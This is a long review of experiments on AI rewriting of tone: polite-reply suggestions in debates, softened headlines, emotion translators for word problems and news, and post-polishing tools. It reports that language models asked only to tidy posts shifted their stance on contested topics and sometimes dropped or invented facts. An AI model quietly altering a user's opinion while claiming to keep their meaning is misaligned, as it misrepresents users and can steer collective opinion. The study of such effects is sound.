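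### Suggestions during arguments about gun control

Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, paired people who disagreed about US gun laws and had them argue in an online chat. The experiment took place in October 2022 with 1,574 participants. In some conversations, chosen at random, one of the two people had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3. Before that person's message went out, the assistant offered three alternatives:

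- A restatement repeated the partner's main point, to show that the writer had understood it.
- A validation acknowledged the partner's view without agreeing, as in "I can see you care a lot about this issue".
- A polite version expressed the writer's own message more courteously.

The writer could send a suggested version, edit it or keep the original. The assistant offered suggestions on every other turn, up to four times in a full conversation. Writers accepted a suggestion about two-thirds of the time, and 40% of the accepted suggestions were the polite version.

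The accepted messages contained more positive emotion, agreement, acknowledgement and hedging than the 899 originals they replaced. The mix of topics, such as background checks and school safety, did not change, but that is weak evidence that the content was preserved. "Perhaps we could look at some limits on assault rifles" has the same topic as "Ban assault rifles" but is a much weaker demand. The extra hedging suggests that some writers' stances became less firm, although hedging can also be just politeness.

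The partners, who received the reworded messages, benefited most. If the assistant had made at least one suggestion, they rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher than people in unassisted chats did, on questions such as whether they felt understood. They were also 2.5 points more willing to respect opponents' views in general, and about 6 points more when the assistant had made all four suggestions. The 6-point figure comes from a smaller group, since only 44% of participants were in chats that ran to full length. The people using the assistant didn't rate their conversations any better, but their respect for opponents rose by about as much as their partners' did.

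Opinions on gun laws shifted slightly in all the conversations, but no more with the assistant than without it. Argyle and colleagues welcomed the lack of difference because they wanted to improve arguments without persuading anyone. They contacted participants again nearly three months later and found no lasting effects.

Writers chose freely among the three kinds of suggestion, so the experiment can't separate the effect of politeness from the effects of the other two, which add content. A partner may have felt understood because the message repeated their argument, regardless of its tone.

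Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, did vary tone separately. They used a language model to write political texts that differed in tone, in whether they gave reasons, in willingness to compromise and in partisanship, then judged the quality of replies from people in the US and UK. All of these except partisanship affected reply quality. Tone, reasons and willingness to compromise together made a high-quality reply 1.6 to 2 times as likely, but reasons and offers of compromise are content, so tone accounts for only part of that gain. Political attitudes again did not change.

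### Milder headlines for unfriendly readers

Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, tested whether milder wording would make conservatives more receptive to a liberal news source. They took ten opinion headlines, each with a short description, from the US outlet MSNBC, choosing the ones that conservatives had trusted least in an earlier test. For the first experiment, OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote them by replacing only emotive words with milder synonyms. For the second, it could rephrase whole sentences to lower the emotion and suit "a conservative communication style".

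Each participant read all ten headlines, a random mix of original and rewritten versions. The first experiment had 176 conservatives, and the second had 176 conservatives and 172 liberals. Feroz and Kunst also had o3-mini simulate each participant by giving it the person's age, gender, race and attitudes and asking it to answer as that person. The table shows how much rewriting changed conservatives' average ratings on seven-point scales.

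| Rating | Synonyms: people | Synonyms: simulated | Reframing: people | Reframing: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased against conservatives | −0.09 | −0.44 | −0.38 | −0.96 |
| Trustworthy | +0.05 | +0.27 | +0.41 | +0.50 |
| Gives the whole story | −0.01 | +0.25 | +0.19 | +0.48 |
| Open to considering the view | +0.04 | +0.29 | +0.32 | +0.53 |

Among real people, all four changes from reframing were modest but statistically distinguishable from zero, while none of the changes from synonyms were. Liberals trusted the reframed headlines slightly more than the originals rather than reacting against them.

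Readers could notice the synonyms when comparing them. Another 100 conservatives who saw both versions of the headlines side by side rated the softened ones slightly less biased (59.4 against 63.1 out of 100). But people normally see only one version, and in that case the milder words made no measurable difference.

### Did the reframed headlines keep their content?

The headline "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate" was reframed to describe the change as "viewed as permitting discrimination". The original is an accusation, but the new version is a report of what unnamed people think, which could be true even if the policy permits no discrimination. The reframing therefore weakened the stance as well as the emotional tone.

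The synonyms weren't perfectly faithful either. Trump's "attack" became "criticism", which suggests that he only spoke against the Act, but the story was about an executive order.

Feroz and Kunst asked separate groups of conservatives to compare the originals with the rewrites. These raters reported a change in factual claims in 24.0% of judgements for the synonyms and 38.1% for the reframing. Feroz and Kunst argue that changes in meaning don't explain the results, because adjusting for how similar in meaning raters found each pair didn't change the effects.

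That adjustment can't show whether the changes in meaning raised trust. Each original shares a single similarity score with its rewrite, and readers saw either version at random, so adding the score to the analysis could hardly alter the estimated difference between versions, whatever its cause. It would be better to check whether the headlines that changed most in meaning also gained the most trust, although ten headlines are probably too few to show this.

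Conservatives may have trusted the reframed headlines more because those headlines made weaker claims. That would be a sensible response, and it wouldn't show that calmer wording had made conservatives less hostile. More trust also isn't always an improvement. Feroz and Kunst did not check whether the headlines were accurate, and they warn that the same method could make readers more receptive to false ones.

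### Simulated readers were too easily impressed

Feroz and Kunst repeated the simulation with five more OpenAI models, including GPT-5. All six models, including the original, predicted that the synonyms would improve all four ratings, which did not happen. For the reframing, all six overestimated the drop in perceived bias, and three predicted a backlash among liberals that did not occur. GPT-5 overestimated the most on three of the four ratings.

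The models also wrongly predicted that reframing would work best on people with a strong political identity. Among real participants, the strength of political identity made no difference, and those with little trust in the media responded most.

Only o3-mini was overestimating its own work, since it had written all the headlines. But a newsroom that tested softened headlines only on readers simulated by any of the six models would have wrongly concluded that the synonyms worked. All six models come from one company and are no longer current, so newer ones may predict better.

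### Adding emotion to the news

In *Emotional Reframing of Economic News using a Large Language Model* (2024), 200 people read versions of three economic articles from the *Washington Post*. GPT-4 rewrote the articles in angry, fearful or hopeful language, and a journalist wrote a neutral version for comparison. The angry and fearful versions produced stronger negative emotions than the neutral one. Hopeful language had little effect, and trust hardly varied.

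In *Negativity Sells?*, Jeng, Kasangu and colleagues (2024) showed 300 people positive or negative headlines written by GPT-4, some paired with images that matched or clashed with the headline's tone. Negative headlines and images produced negative emotions, while positive ones had little effect. Participants were also more willing to pay for a news service that showed them negative headlines and images.

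A much larger body of data suggests that publishers have less reason to avoid neutralising text. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* covers more than 150,000 randomised headline tests on 398 news platforms and reports no average effect of negative language on engagement, though the effect varied widely between platforms. In the accompanying experiments, readers who wanted credible information took negative language as a sign of manipulation.

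*When AI Rewrites the News* (Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether neutral wording calms readers compared with the article as published, which neither of the GPT-4 experiments did. The study used one article, about local officials who no longer counted on help from FEMA, the US disaster agency. Language models rewrote it in four versions, combining neutral or extreme emotion with one or several viewpoints. Each version had 45 readers, and another 45 read the original. In the table, emotions are rated from 1 to 5, and bias and trust from 1 to 7.

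| Version | Anger | Disgust | Anxiety | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.93 | 2.62 | 2.84 | 5.00 | 5.38 |
| Neutral, balanced | 3.02 | 3.07 | 3.07 | 4.80 | 5.27 |
| Neutral, one-sided | 3.24 | 2.80 | 3.20 | 5.02 | 5.20 |
| Extreme, balanced | 3.51 | 3.36 | 3.40 | 5.36 | 5.44 |
| Extreme, one-sided | 3.18 | 3.36 | 3.53 | 5.16 | 5.42 |

Both extreme versions caused significantly more disgust than the original, and the one-sided extreme version caused more anxiety. The neutral versions did not reduce any of the three negative emotions. Their averages were slightly higher than the original's, probably by chance.

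Surprisingly, readers rated the versions that left out the opposing view about as balanced as those that included it. Either they didn't notice the omission or they weren't reading closely, and there are signs of the second. Khatiwada and colleagues discarded 115 of the 225 participants' written comments because they were copied, off-topic, apparently written by AI or otherwise unusable, but kept the same people's ratings. Readers of the original also reported more happiness (3.47) than anger, which is odd for an article about disasters.

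The design has other weaknesses. Khatiwada and colleagues recruited participants in batches, apparently one version at a time, so the groups may have differed from the start. The rewrites also changed content. The neutral versions used fewer direct quotations, and the one-sided versions left out opposing views on purpose.

According to the paper's abstract, telling readers that AI had modified the article modestly improved trust, but the results show a small fall in trust of about 0.26 points (p = 0.042). Disclosure may not have caused the fall, because participants also saw the original article before giving their second ratings and could have been reacting to the differences between the two versions.

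### Does neutral wording reduce hostility?

Whether neutralising a text makes readers less hostile depends on what they are hostile to. For anger at the news itself, the experiments show that adding emotion makes people feel worse, but they don't show that removing it makes people feel better. The FEMA article was an ordinary news report with little anger to remove. Neutralising a furious opinion piece might have more effect, but that would have to be tested separately.

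The synonym experiment comes closest to testing whether tone alone affects trust in a source, and it found no increase in trust. But it didn't test neutral wording, because the instructions limited o3-mini to about two changes per sentence and required each new word to remain emotive. Reframing increased trust, but it also weakened the claims.

There is better evidence that changing the tone affects readers when the text is a hostile message between people who are arguing. Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues found that tone affects the quality of replies. Argyle and colleagues found that rephrased messages increased respect for opponents, though partly because the rephrasing added acknowledgements. Tone probably matters more in a conversation because rudeness there is aimed at the reader.

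The kind of negativity a rewriter removes also matters. Another version of the abstract of *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* reports that negative emotion increased hostility between political camps, but a negative tone could reduce favouritism towards one's own party when readers wanted credible information. If that holds more widely, removing criticism along with anger may lose something useful.

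### Field experiments on social media

Except for the headline tests on news platforms, these studies took place in settings that researchers created, usually in a single session. Two large field experiments tried to make real social media less divisive, but they changed which posts people saw, not how the posts were worded.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, a browser extension used a language model to find posts on X that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. It moved these posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people. Moving them up increased participants' dislike of the other side, and moving them down reduced it.

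In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test on Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election. They compared the platforms' usual feeds with five alternatives. One moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up and insulting ones down, and others added or replaced posts. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other by about 1.5 points out of 100. The overall measure of polarisation fell by only 0.027 standard deviations, and empathy for the other side did not measurably change.

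These results are weak evidence about tone, because a hostile post and its replacement also differ in subject, author and claims. Adding AI text to a discussion has similar complications. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) found that AI summaries in simulated feeds improved the quality of people's comments, but people participated less and their writing became more like the summaries.

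A direct field test would show everyone the same posts, with calmer wording for a random half of the readers. The researchers would have to check that each post kept its author's stance, since AI edits can shift it even when no one requests it, and decide what to tell the readers. Khatiwada and colleagues asked participants about AI summaries that made distressing news less upsetting without changing the facts. They found that 29.3% were comfortable with this unconditionally, while 33.8% wanted a clear label and 24.9% wanted human oversight. A label would respect those wishes, but readers who know that a post has been softened may imagine the angrier original.

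## Tests of whether the facts survive neutral rewriting (from 2024)

One test used since 2024 has a second language model answer questions that require the facts in the original text. The model answers them once from the original and once from the neutral rewrite, and if it does about as well with both, the facts it needed have probably survived. This avoids the main fault of embedding similarity, which hardly changes when a number in the text changes, but it tests only the facts that the questions depend on.

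### Neutralising sarcastic passages

Many chatbots look up relevant passages and read them before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Most tests of it use text from Wikipedia, which is neutral in tone, but web pages are often sarcastic or angry. In *Emotional RAG LLMs*, Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2024) built a test with sarcastic text by taking questions whose answers are in Wikipedia and having language models rewrite the relevant passages. Some rewrites were meant to keep the facts. For others, a model first replaced facts with false ones, including the answer to the question if the passage contained it.

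Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Reading with Intent*, then trained a translator to make such passages neutral:

1. Five language models rewrote about 371,000 Wikipedia passages in eleven tones, including anger, envy and sarcasm. A random choice of model for each passage and tone kept any one model's habits from dominating.
2. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 texts, each in ten parallel versions. The prompt named the tone of the source and the wanted tone, and the model learned to predict the matching version word by word.
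3. In a tenth of the training examples the two tones were the same, so the model also learned to leave a text alone.

The translator was tested on 1,350 human-written Reddit posts. These posts had no parallel versions, so the translator changed each one to another tone and then back. Three raters per post compared the result with the output of the same Llama model without the extra training. For most emotions, the raters preferred the trained model's factual content, but this preference doesn't show what share of the facts either model kept.

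The printed examples suggest that the share was sometimes low. One post called a group a cult and said this was sad and scary. After the round trip, the post said the group's members were "not human anymore" and "coming for us all". Most of the change in content happened during the translation back, when the translator had to add fear.

In another example, the sarcastic post "how dare you lie about Glorious Best Buy, that computer is only $1999.99" was neutralized to "The price of the Glorious Best Buy computer is $1999.99." The translator kept the price but lost the mockery, and it left in "Glorious" as if it were part of the shop's name. The poster presumably meant that the computer was too expensive, so a neutral version would have to state that opinion outright to preserve it.

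### Did the reader still find the answers?

The table shows how often six models answered correctly from the original Wikipedia passages, from the factually correct sarcastic versions, and from those sarcastic versions after the translator neutralised them. The Mistral results come from a revised version of the 2024 paper.

| Model reading the passages | Original | Sarcastic | Neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|
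| Llama 2 7B | 49.0% | 46.9% | 50.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 47.6% | 46.4% | 52.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 44.1% | 42.3% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2 72B | 49.2% | 48.7% | 48.9% |
| Mistral 8B | 46.7% | 46.5% | 45.6% |
| Mistral Large | 47.0% | 46.7% | 45.9% |

Neutralising raised the accuracy of the Llama and Qwen models by 2.8 points on average, with most of the gain coming from Llama 2, and lowered the accuracy of the two Mistral models by nearly a point. Comparing the results with those for the original passages is a better test of whether the facts survived. Four of the six models scored only 0.3 to 1.1 points lower on text that had been rewritten twice than on the originals, so few of the necessary facts seem to have been lost.

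This test is lenient. Each model was given ten passages per question, so a fact missing from one passage could still be in another, and a model may have learned some answers in training. Both Llama 2 models did better with the neutralised passages than with the originals, even though the rewrites can't have contained more of the facts. The translator's style may have suited these models.

Neutralising also preserves false claims. When sarcastic passages with false facts were mixed with accurate ones, neutralising changed the average accuracy of the Llama and Qwen models by less than half a point. Readers can sometimes tell from a sarcastic tone that a claim isn't meant literally, and a neutral rewrite removes that cue.

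*Emotion is Not Just a Label* (Reichman, Avsian and colleagues, 2026) used passages from old books to test whether emotion in human writing affects a language model's reading comprehension. Llama 3.1 8B answered 48% of questions correctly on neutral passages and 31% to 39% on emotional ones. But the passages for each emotion differed in content, and the neutral ones averaged 177 words, against 44 to 77 for the others. The difference in accuracy could therefore come from content or length, and a stricter test needs to use the same content in each tone.

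### A translator for word problems

Arithmetic problems are useful for testing whether facts survive rewriting because each has one right answer, which usually changes if the rewriter alters a number or a relation such as "twice as many". In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) had the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite 10,000 such problems to express anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or surprise. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the pairs of original and rewritten problems, training it both to add an emotion and to remove one.

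Training minimised the sum of two losses:

$$L = L_{\text{gen}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{emo}}, \qquad L_{\text{emo}} = \frac{1}{100}\lVert h_s - h_t\rVert^2$$

The generation loss, $L_{\text{gen}}$, is the same word-by-word loss used to train BART on pairs of toxic and polite sentences. The emotion loss, $L_{\text{emo}}$, compares the translator's activations with those of a separate emotion classifier. A program reduces each set of activations to a list of 100 numbers, $h_s$ for the translator and $h_t$ for the classifier, and the loss is small when the two lists are close. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the emotion loss counts.

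Suppose training could produce either of two translators. The first writes good text, with a generation loss of 0.5 and an emotion loss of 0.10. The second writes gibberish full of sad words, with losses of 5 and 0.05. With $\lambda$ at 0.02, the total losses are 0.502 and 5.001, so training favours the first. With $\lambda$ at 400, they are 40.5 and 25, so training favours the second.

The table shows results for adding emotion to 100 math problems. An automatic check looked for every number and quantity word from the original in the rewrite. Claude Haiku 4.5 and paid human raters also judged whether the problem was still mathematically the same in 20 rewrites at each setting.

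| $\lambda$ | Emotional intensity (human rating, 1–10) | Numbers preserved | Same problem, according to Claude | Same problem, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5.6 | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 5.0 | 98.0% | 100% | 98% |
| 100 | 6.7 | 66.5% | 10% | 83% |
| 400 | 8.1 | 0.2% | 0% | 38% |

One problem is to work out how much a company earns in two weeks if it makes 5,000 chocolate bars a day and sells them for $2 each. At 0.02, in the sad version, the company makes them on "one lonely day" for "a mere $2". At 400, the output is a string of phrases about sadness and a forgotten heart, with no company, numbers or question.

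The human raters missed some changes, so perfect agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks. At the highest setting, almost no output contained the right numbers, yet raters still judged the problem to be the same 38% of the time. They also approved a version of another problem in which boxes of 50 marbles had become empty. The automatic check would pass this version too, because all the numbers were still there, but Claude noticed the change.

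Up to a $\lambda$ of 4, intensity and preservation changed little. Much higher settings made the text more emotional but destroyed the problem, much as strong steering vectors damage a model's writing. In further tests at settings in between, the problem was broken in about 5% of outputs at a $\lambda$ of 10, 23% at 40 and 39% at 70. All these figures are for adding emotion. Dokme and colleagues did not measure how the translator's errors change when it neutralises text more or less thoroughly.

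### Elvis drives home

The main test used translators trained with $\lambda$ at 0.5 or lower. The translators rewrote 900 problems in each of the six emotions, and the 5,400 results were then neutralised. The neutralising step used only the emotional version as input, so it could not copy a missing number from the original.

In one problem, Elvis drives west from his house for 5 hours, then east for 8 hours, at 18 miles per hour. He ends up 3 hours' drive from home, or 54 miles. The disgusted version has him drive for "a disgusting 5 hours" and "slobber his way back east" for "another revolting 8 hours". A small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, solved the original but answered 234 to the disgusted version because it added the two journeys together. In the neutralised version, Elvis again drives west for 5 hours and east for 8, and the model correctly answered 54.

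Eighteen models took the full test. This table gives their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that supplied 400 of the 900 questions, without an instruction to reason step by step:

| Model | Original | Emotional | Neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.5% | 64.5% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.0% | 78.5% | 82.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.8% | 93.7% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4o | 98.0% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
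| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| Average of 12 open models | 78.6% | 73.5% | 77.4% |
| Average of 6 frontier models | 96.5% | 94.2% | 95.0% |

Dokme and colleagues estimated that emotional wording lowered accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points, with disgust doing the most harm and joy the least. GPT-5.4, since overtaken by newer models, lost only 0.3 to 1.5 points across the three question sets and two prompting methods, which is too little to distinguish from chance in a test of this size. Rewriting GSM8K problems in neutral language did not help the model.

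Strong models are still useful for checking whether the content survived. They solve nearly all the original problems, so their scores would have fallen sharply if neutralising had often changed the right answer. The six frontier models' average accuracy was 1.5 points lower on the neutralised problems than on the originals for GSM8K, and less than half a point lower for the other two sets. The two successive rewrites therefore seem to have changed few of the right answers.

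The other main evidence is that models often recover when the emotional wording is neutralised. In 6,388 cases a model solved the original problem but failed the emotional version, and in 4,488 of them (70%) it solved the neutralised one. The emotional version must usually have kept the necessary facts, because the neutraliser had no other source for them. The 70% is probably slightly too high, because some failures were accidents of wording that any new version might have fixed. The averages don't have this problem. For the twelve open models, neutralising GSM8K problems regained 3.9 of the 5.1 points lost.

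### Errors in the neutral versions

Before the test, Claude Haiku 4.5 compared the rewrites with the originals, people reviewed every case it flagged, and the researchers replaced the bad ones. Adding emotion had altered the mathematics in 0.8% to 1.4% of cases before this filtering, and neutralising in 2.0% to 3.0%. Neutralising typically went wrong by dropping a quantity word such as "each" or by asking about something slightly different. Someone who neutralises problems with the translator but without a filter can therefore expect it to alter roughly one in every 30 to 50, or more if Claude missed some errors.

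Neutralising may be harder because the translator has to decide which words can be removed without changing the facts. For example, "only" adds sadness in "she only had 20 marbles left", but in "only the red marbles count" it is a condition of the problem.

A right answer also doesn't prove that every fact survived. In one problem, Tom buys a bedroom set for $3,000, sells his old one for $1,000 to cover part of the price, and owes 10% of the rest each month. The sad version adds that the $3,000 was his entire savings. The neutral version removes the sadness but keeps the claim that he spent his savings. The answer is still $200 a month, so the test counts the rewrite as a success despite the invented detail.

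Rewriting also removed facts. One science question describes research on splitting water with sunlight and says that the oxygen will go into the environment and the hydrogen will be used for fuel. The sad version replaced the fuel with "a fleeting, artificial purpose", and the neutral version left out what happens to either gas. The model still chose the right option out of four. The question contains no numbers, so a check for missing numbers would not have caught these losses.

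### Was emotion the cause?

Rewriting a problem might confuse a model whatever the tone. To test this, Dokme and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 pad the originals with neutral words to about the length of the emotional versions. In the padded version, Elvis drives "steadily" west for "exactly" 5 hours from his "comfortable" house. Accuracy on the padded problems differed from accuracy on the originals by a little over one point on average, and was sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

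They also tried other unusual styles on two models. Shakespearean and bureaucratic versions did not lower accuracy. Versions with details of decay and grime, told flatly without emotion words, lowered it by about 3.5 points, as much as the emotional versions did. Disturbing content can therefore lower accuracy as much as emotional wording does, and calmer synonyms would not remove that effect.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, found a much smaller effect when they put one emotional sentence before an unchanged question. Accuracy usually changed very little across six sets of questions and three models. The two results are compatible because an opening sentence about the user's mood is easy to ignore, while in *TEMPER* the emotional words are mixed in with the numbers. Telling models to ignore emotional language in *TEMPER* reduced the loss of accuracy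 for only two of eight models and increased it for five.

### Calming the news

News items have no answer key, so tests of news rewriting have relied mainly on automatic measures. Inoshita's MALLET, a system for toning down news, uses GPT-4.1-mini and has two settings. "Balanced" replaces sensational words and produces one sentence, and "cool" also adds a sentence of background. In both settings, the model is told to keep all facts, names and numbers.

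The table gives the average emotional stimulus, which is a classifier's combined probability of anger, fear and surprise:

| Category | Original | Balanced | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.659 | 0.660 | 0.645 |
| Sport | 0.393 | 0.312 | 0.260 |
| Business | 0.500 | 0.396 | 0.350 |
| Science and technology | 0.374 | 0.308 | 0.299 |
| All | 0.482 | 0.419 | 0.389 |

Overall, the score fell by 13% with the balanced setting and 19% with the cool one. Inoshita attributes the larger drop to the extra sentence, which makes more of the text neutral, so the drop doesn't show that the cool setting worded the news more mildly. Much of the calming effect came from adding content.

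Most of the drop was in anger, whose average probability fell from 0.34 to 0.24, while fear and surprise stayed about the same. The rewrites were harder to read, especially the balanced ones, because the model tended to use more abstract words to fit everything into one sentence. No human readers judged whether the items felt calmer or kept their facts.

### Emotive wording and emotive facts

World news hardly changed because words such as "attack" and "explosion" often state what happened. A text can be upsetting because of its wording or because of its facts, and a faithful rewriter can change only the wording. To distinguish the two, a rewriter can replace the emotive word with a calmer one and check whether any factual claim has changed. These examples are invented:

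| Original | Calmer version | Change to the facts |
|---|---|---|
| The minister slammed the report. | The minister criticised the report. | None |
| Profits collapsed by 4%. | Profits fell by 4%. | None |
| An attack killed nine people. | An incident killed nine people. | No longer says that someone did it on purpose |
| Soldiers massacred 30 villagers. | Thirty villagers died. | No longer says who killed them, or that anyone did |
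| Nine people died. | – | No emotive word to replace |

The same word can be emotive or factual, depending on context. "Attack" is emotive in a headline about a senator who attacks a budget, but factual in a report of a bombing. A program that replaces words from a list would treat both uses alike. "Massacred" is harder to replace because it expresses horror and also means that the soldiers killed many people, probably defenceless ones. "Soldiers killed 30 villagers" keeps most of the factual meaning in calmer language.

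So a lower emotion score isn't always better. If a rewritten report of a bombing scored as low as a football result, the rewriter would probably have left out the bombing. The flat score for world news may mean that GPT-4.1-mini correctly kept the violent facts, but it could also have left in some sensational wording. The classifier can't distinguish these possibilities, so someone would have to read the rewrites to find out.

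### Are calming and accuracy independent?

Inoshita concludes that a system can control emotional stimulus and preservation of meaning independently, because there was almost no correlation between how far an item's stimulus fell and how similar the item remained to its original (−0.04 with the balanced setting and −0.05 with the cool one).

This compares different news items at the same setting, so it doesn't show what happens to one item as the rewriting gets stronger. Testing the claim would require rewriting the same items at several strengths and counting the facts that survive at each.

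*TEMPER* did vary strength, but towards more emotion. Number preservation stayed near 98% as $\lambda$ rose from 0.02 to 4 and fell only at higher settings. A study limited to the lower settings might therefore also have suggested that emotion and accuracy were independent. Calming could follow a similar pattern, with mild rewriting doing little damage and instructions to remove all emotion doing much more.

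The measures of meaning are also weak. They were embedding similarity and a one-way entailment check, which does not detect omissions. The entailment check found contradictions in 1.9% of balanced items and 3.6% of cool ones (about 15 and 29 of the 800), but the classifier may have mislabelled some of these.

*MANTIS* (2026), a study of fake news detection published in October, used GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash to change the style, emotion or framing of news without changing its claims. Two annotators compared 60 rewrites with their originals and found that 58 had kept the factual claims. This is encouraging for newer models, but a sample of 60 is consistent with a true error rate from about 1% to 11%. Only some of the rewrites changed emotion, and some of those made the text more emotional.

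Longer articles leave more room for omission. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026), rewriting shortened entertainment articles from 231 words to 139 on average and kept only about half of the named people, places and organisations. Yet a manual review found that nine of ten rewrites had kept the key facts well enough for the study. A reader may not need every name, but people would probably disagree about which facts are key, especially if they were among those left out.

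### Why testimony and political argument are harder

These results cover short texts, mostly word problems, news items and encyclopaedia passages. Dokme and colleagues note that they did not test medical case reports or legal complaints, where emotional and technical language are harder to separate.

A word problem is easier to neutralise partly because the feeling in it was never information. A program added disgust to Elvis's journey, and another step took it away. There was a neutral original to compare the result with, and nobody needed to know how Elvis felt. A witness statement is usually emotional from the start, and the feeling may be part of the evidence. Take an invented example:

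> He slammed the door and I was terrified, because I knew he still had the knife.

A calm version might be "He closed the door, and the witness was concerned that he might be armed." This omits the force with which he closed the door, reduces terror to concern, and turns the witness's certainty about the knife into a suspicion. "The witness states that he slammed the door, that she was terrified, and that she knew he still had the knife" keeps all three details in a neutral narrator's tone. It reports her fear as a fact, so an emotion classifier would probably still give it a high score for fear.

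Researchers could test such rewrites with questions written in advance, such as whether the man had a knife and how sure the witness was. But a lawyer may not know at the start which details will matter. In a word problem, the question at the end determines which details matter, so researchers can ignore a false statement about Tom's savings, but the same statement could be central in a fraud case.

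Political arguments are also hard to test because people disagree about which parts are facts. "The government abandoned these families" could mean that it ended a payment, broke a promise or did too little. A neutral rewriter has to choose one meaning or leave the accusation vague. Readers on different sides may disagree about which version is accurate, so there is no agreed answer to mark the rewrite against.

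## Unrequested changes of stance and feeling (from 2025)

In most of the tests so far, researchers asked a model to change a text's tone. But many people only ask a model to tidy a post, correct an essay or shorten an article, and they expect the opinion and its force to stay the same. Since 2025, several teams have compared texts before and after such edits and found that both the opinion and the feeling often change.

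### Polished posts on contested topics

For more than two years, LinkedIn offered users a button to improve draft posts. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested how such a tool affects opinions. They gave nine models human-written texts on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and school uniforms. In one task the models improved Twitter posts, and in the other they turned a one-sentence argument into a post. The models' standing instruction was to make posts clear and concise "while keeping the user's voice and meaning".

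The researchers scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). A program measures the cosine similarity between the text's embedding and the average embedding of human texts in favour, $s_+$, and does the same for human texts against, $s_-$. The score is

$$x = \frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau}+e^{s_-/\tau}}$$

where the constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the score responds to the difference. Tsirtsis and colleagues averaged the scores from five embedding models, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. The bias of a rewrite is its score minus the original's, $\beta = y - x$.

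Suppose $\tau$ is 0.05 and a post about feminism has similarities of 0.62 (in favour) and 0.58 (against). It scores 0.69. If the improved version has similarities of 0.64 and 0.57, it scores 0.80, and the bias is +0.11.

The main analysis left out rewrites that switched sides, because a user would be unlikely to post them, but including them gave similar results. Models from different companies mostly shifted opinions in the same directions. According to the University of Oxford's summary of the study, *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*, the models moved posts towards gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and against atheism and the death penalty.

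The shifts partly matched the opinions in the models' own statements on each topic, which they wrote on request, with a correlation of 0.41. Atheism was an exception, because the models' statements about it were favourable but their edits made posts less favourable to it. A model's stated opinion therefore does not reliably predict how it will edit.

### What the opinion score can miss

The score measures how confident the classifiers are about which side a text takes, not how strongly the text takes it. If a post only became clearer, its score would also move away from 0.5. This would raise the scores of posts in favour and lower those of posts against, but the researchers used equal numbers of each, so these changes should roughly cancel out.

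It is harder to rule out that polishing simply makes posts sound more positive, whatever the topic, and that the classifiers partly mistake this for support. One model, Gemma 3 12B, made the Twitter posts more favourable on five of six topics, including both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. A political bias would be unlikely to favour both. The shifts against atheism and the death penalty suggest that positive wording isn't the whole explanation.

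No human readers scored the rewrites, and the classifiers correctly classified only 87% of the original Twitter posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues checked that the scores change as expected. When they added a political viewpoint to the instructions, the shift in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed as the viewpoint became more conservative.

The models were also asked to improve the posts, and one of the three requests was to make a post "more engaging", which encourages stronger wording. An instruction to neutralise posts might instead move opinions towards the middle, or it might leave the same bias in place.

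### How a small shift can accumulate

On a social network, people read edited posts, adjust their views and write new posts, which the AI edits again. Tsirtsis and colleagues represent this with a version of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard formula in mathematical sociology. In each round, a person's new opinion is a mixture of their original opinion and the opinions they read:

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda\,x_i(0) + (1-\lambda)\sum_j W_{ij}\,f(x_j(t))$$

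Here $x_i(t)$ is person $i$'s opinion in round $t$, and $\lambda$ is their stubbornness. $W_{ij}$ is the share of person $i$'s attention that goes to person $j$, and $f$ is the change that the AI makes to an opinion. In the simplest version,

$$f(x) = mx + (1-m)\nu$$

so each edit moves an opinion part of the way towards $\nu$, the one opinion that the AI leaves unchanged. The smaller $m$ is, the further the opinion moves.

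Suppose two friends read only each other's posts. Both start at 0.40, slightly against a proposal, and their stubbornness is 0.2. Without AI, each reads a post at 0.40 and neither changes their mind. If an AI with $m = 0.9$ and $\nu = 0.8$ edits every post, a post written at 0.40 appears at 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.44. The friend who reads it moves to 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.44 = 0.432 and writes their next post at that value.

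| Round | Opinion each friend holds | Opinion in the edited posts |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.400 | 0.440 |
| 1 | 0.432 | 0.469 |
| 2 | 0.455 | 0.490 |
| 3 | 0.472 | 0.504 |
| 10 | 0.510 | 0.539 |
| Eventually | 0.514 | 0.543 |

The friends end up slightly in favour, although neither has ever met anyone who supports the proposal. A single edit shifted the original opinion by 0.04, but the final shift is 0.114. Setting $x(t+1)$ equal to $x(t)$ and solving gives the general rule:

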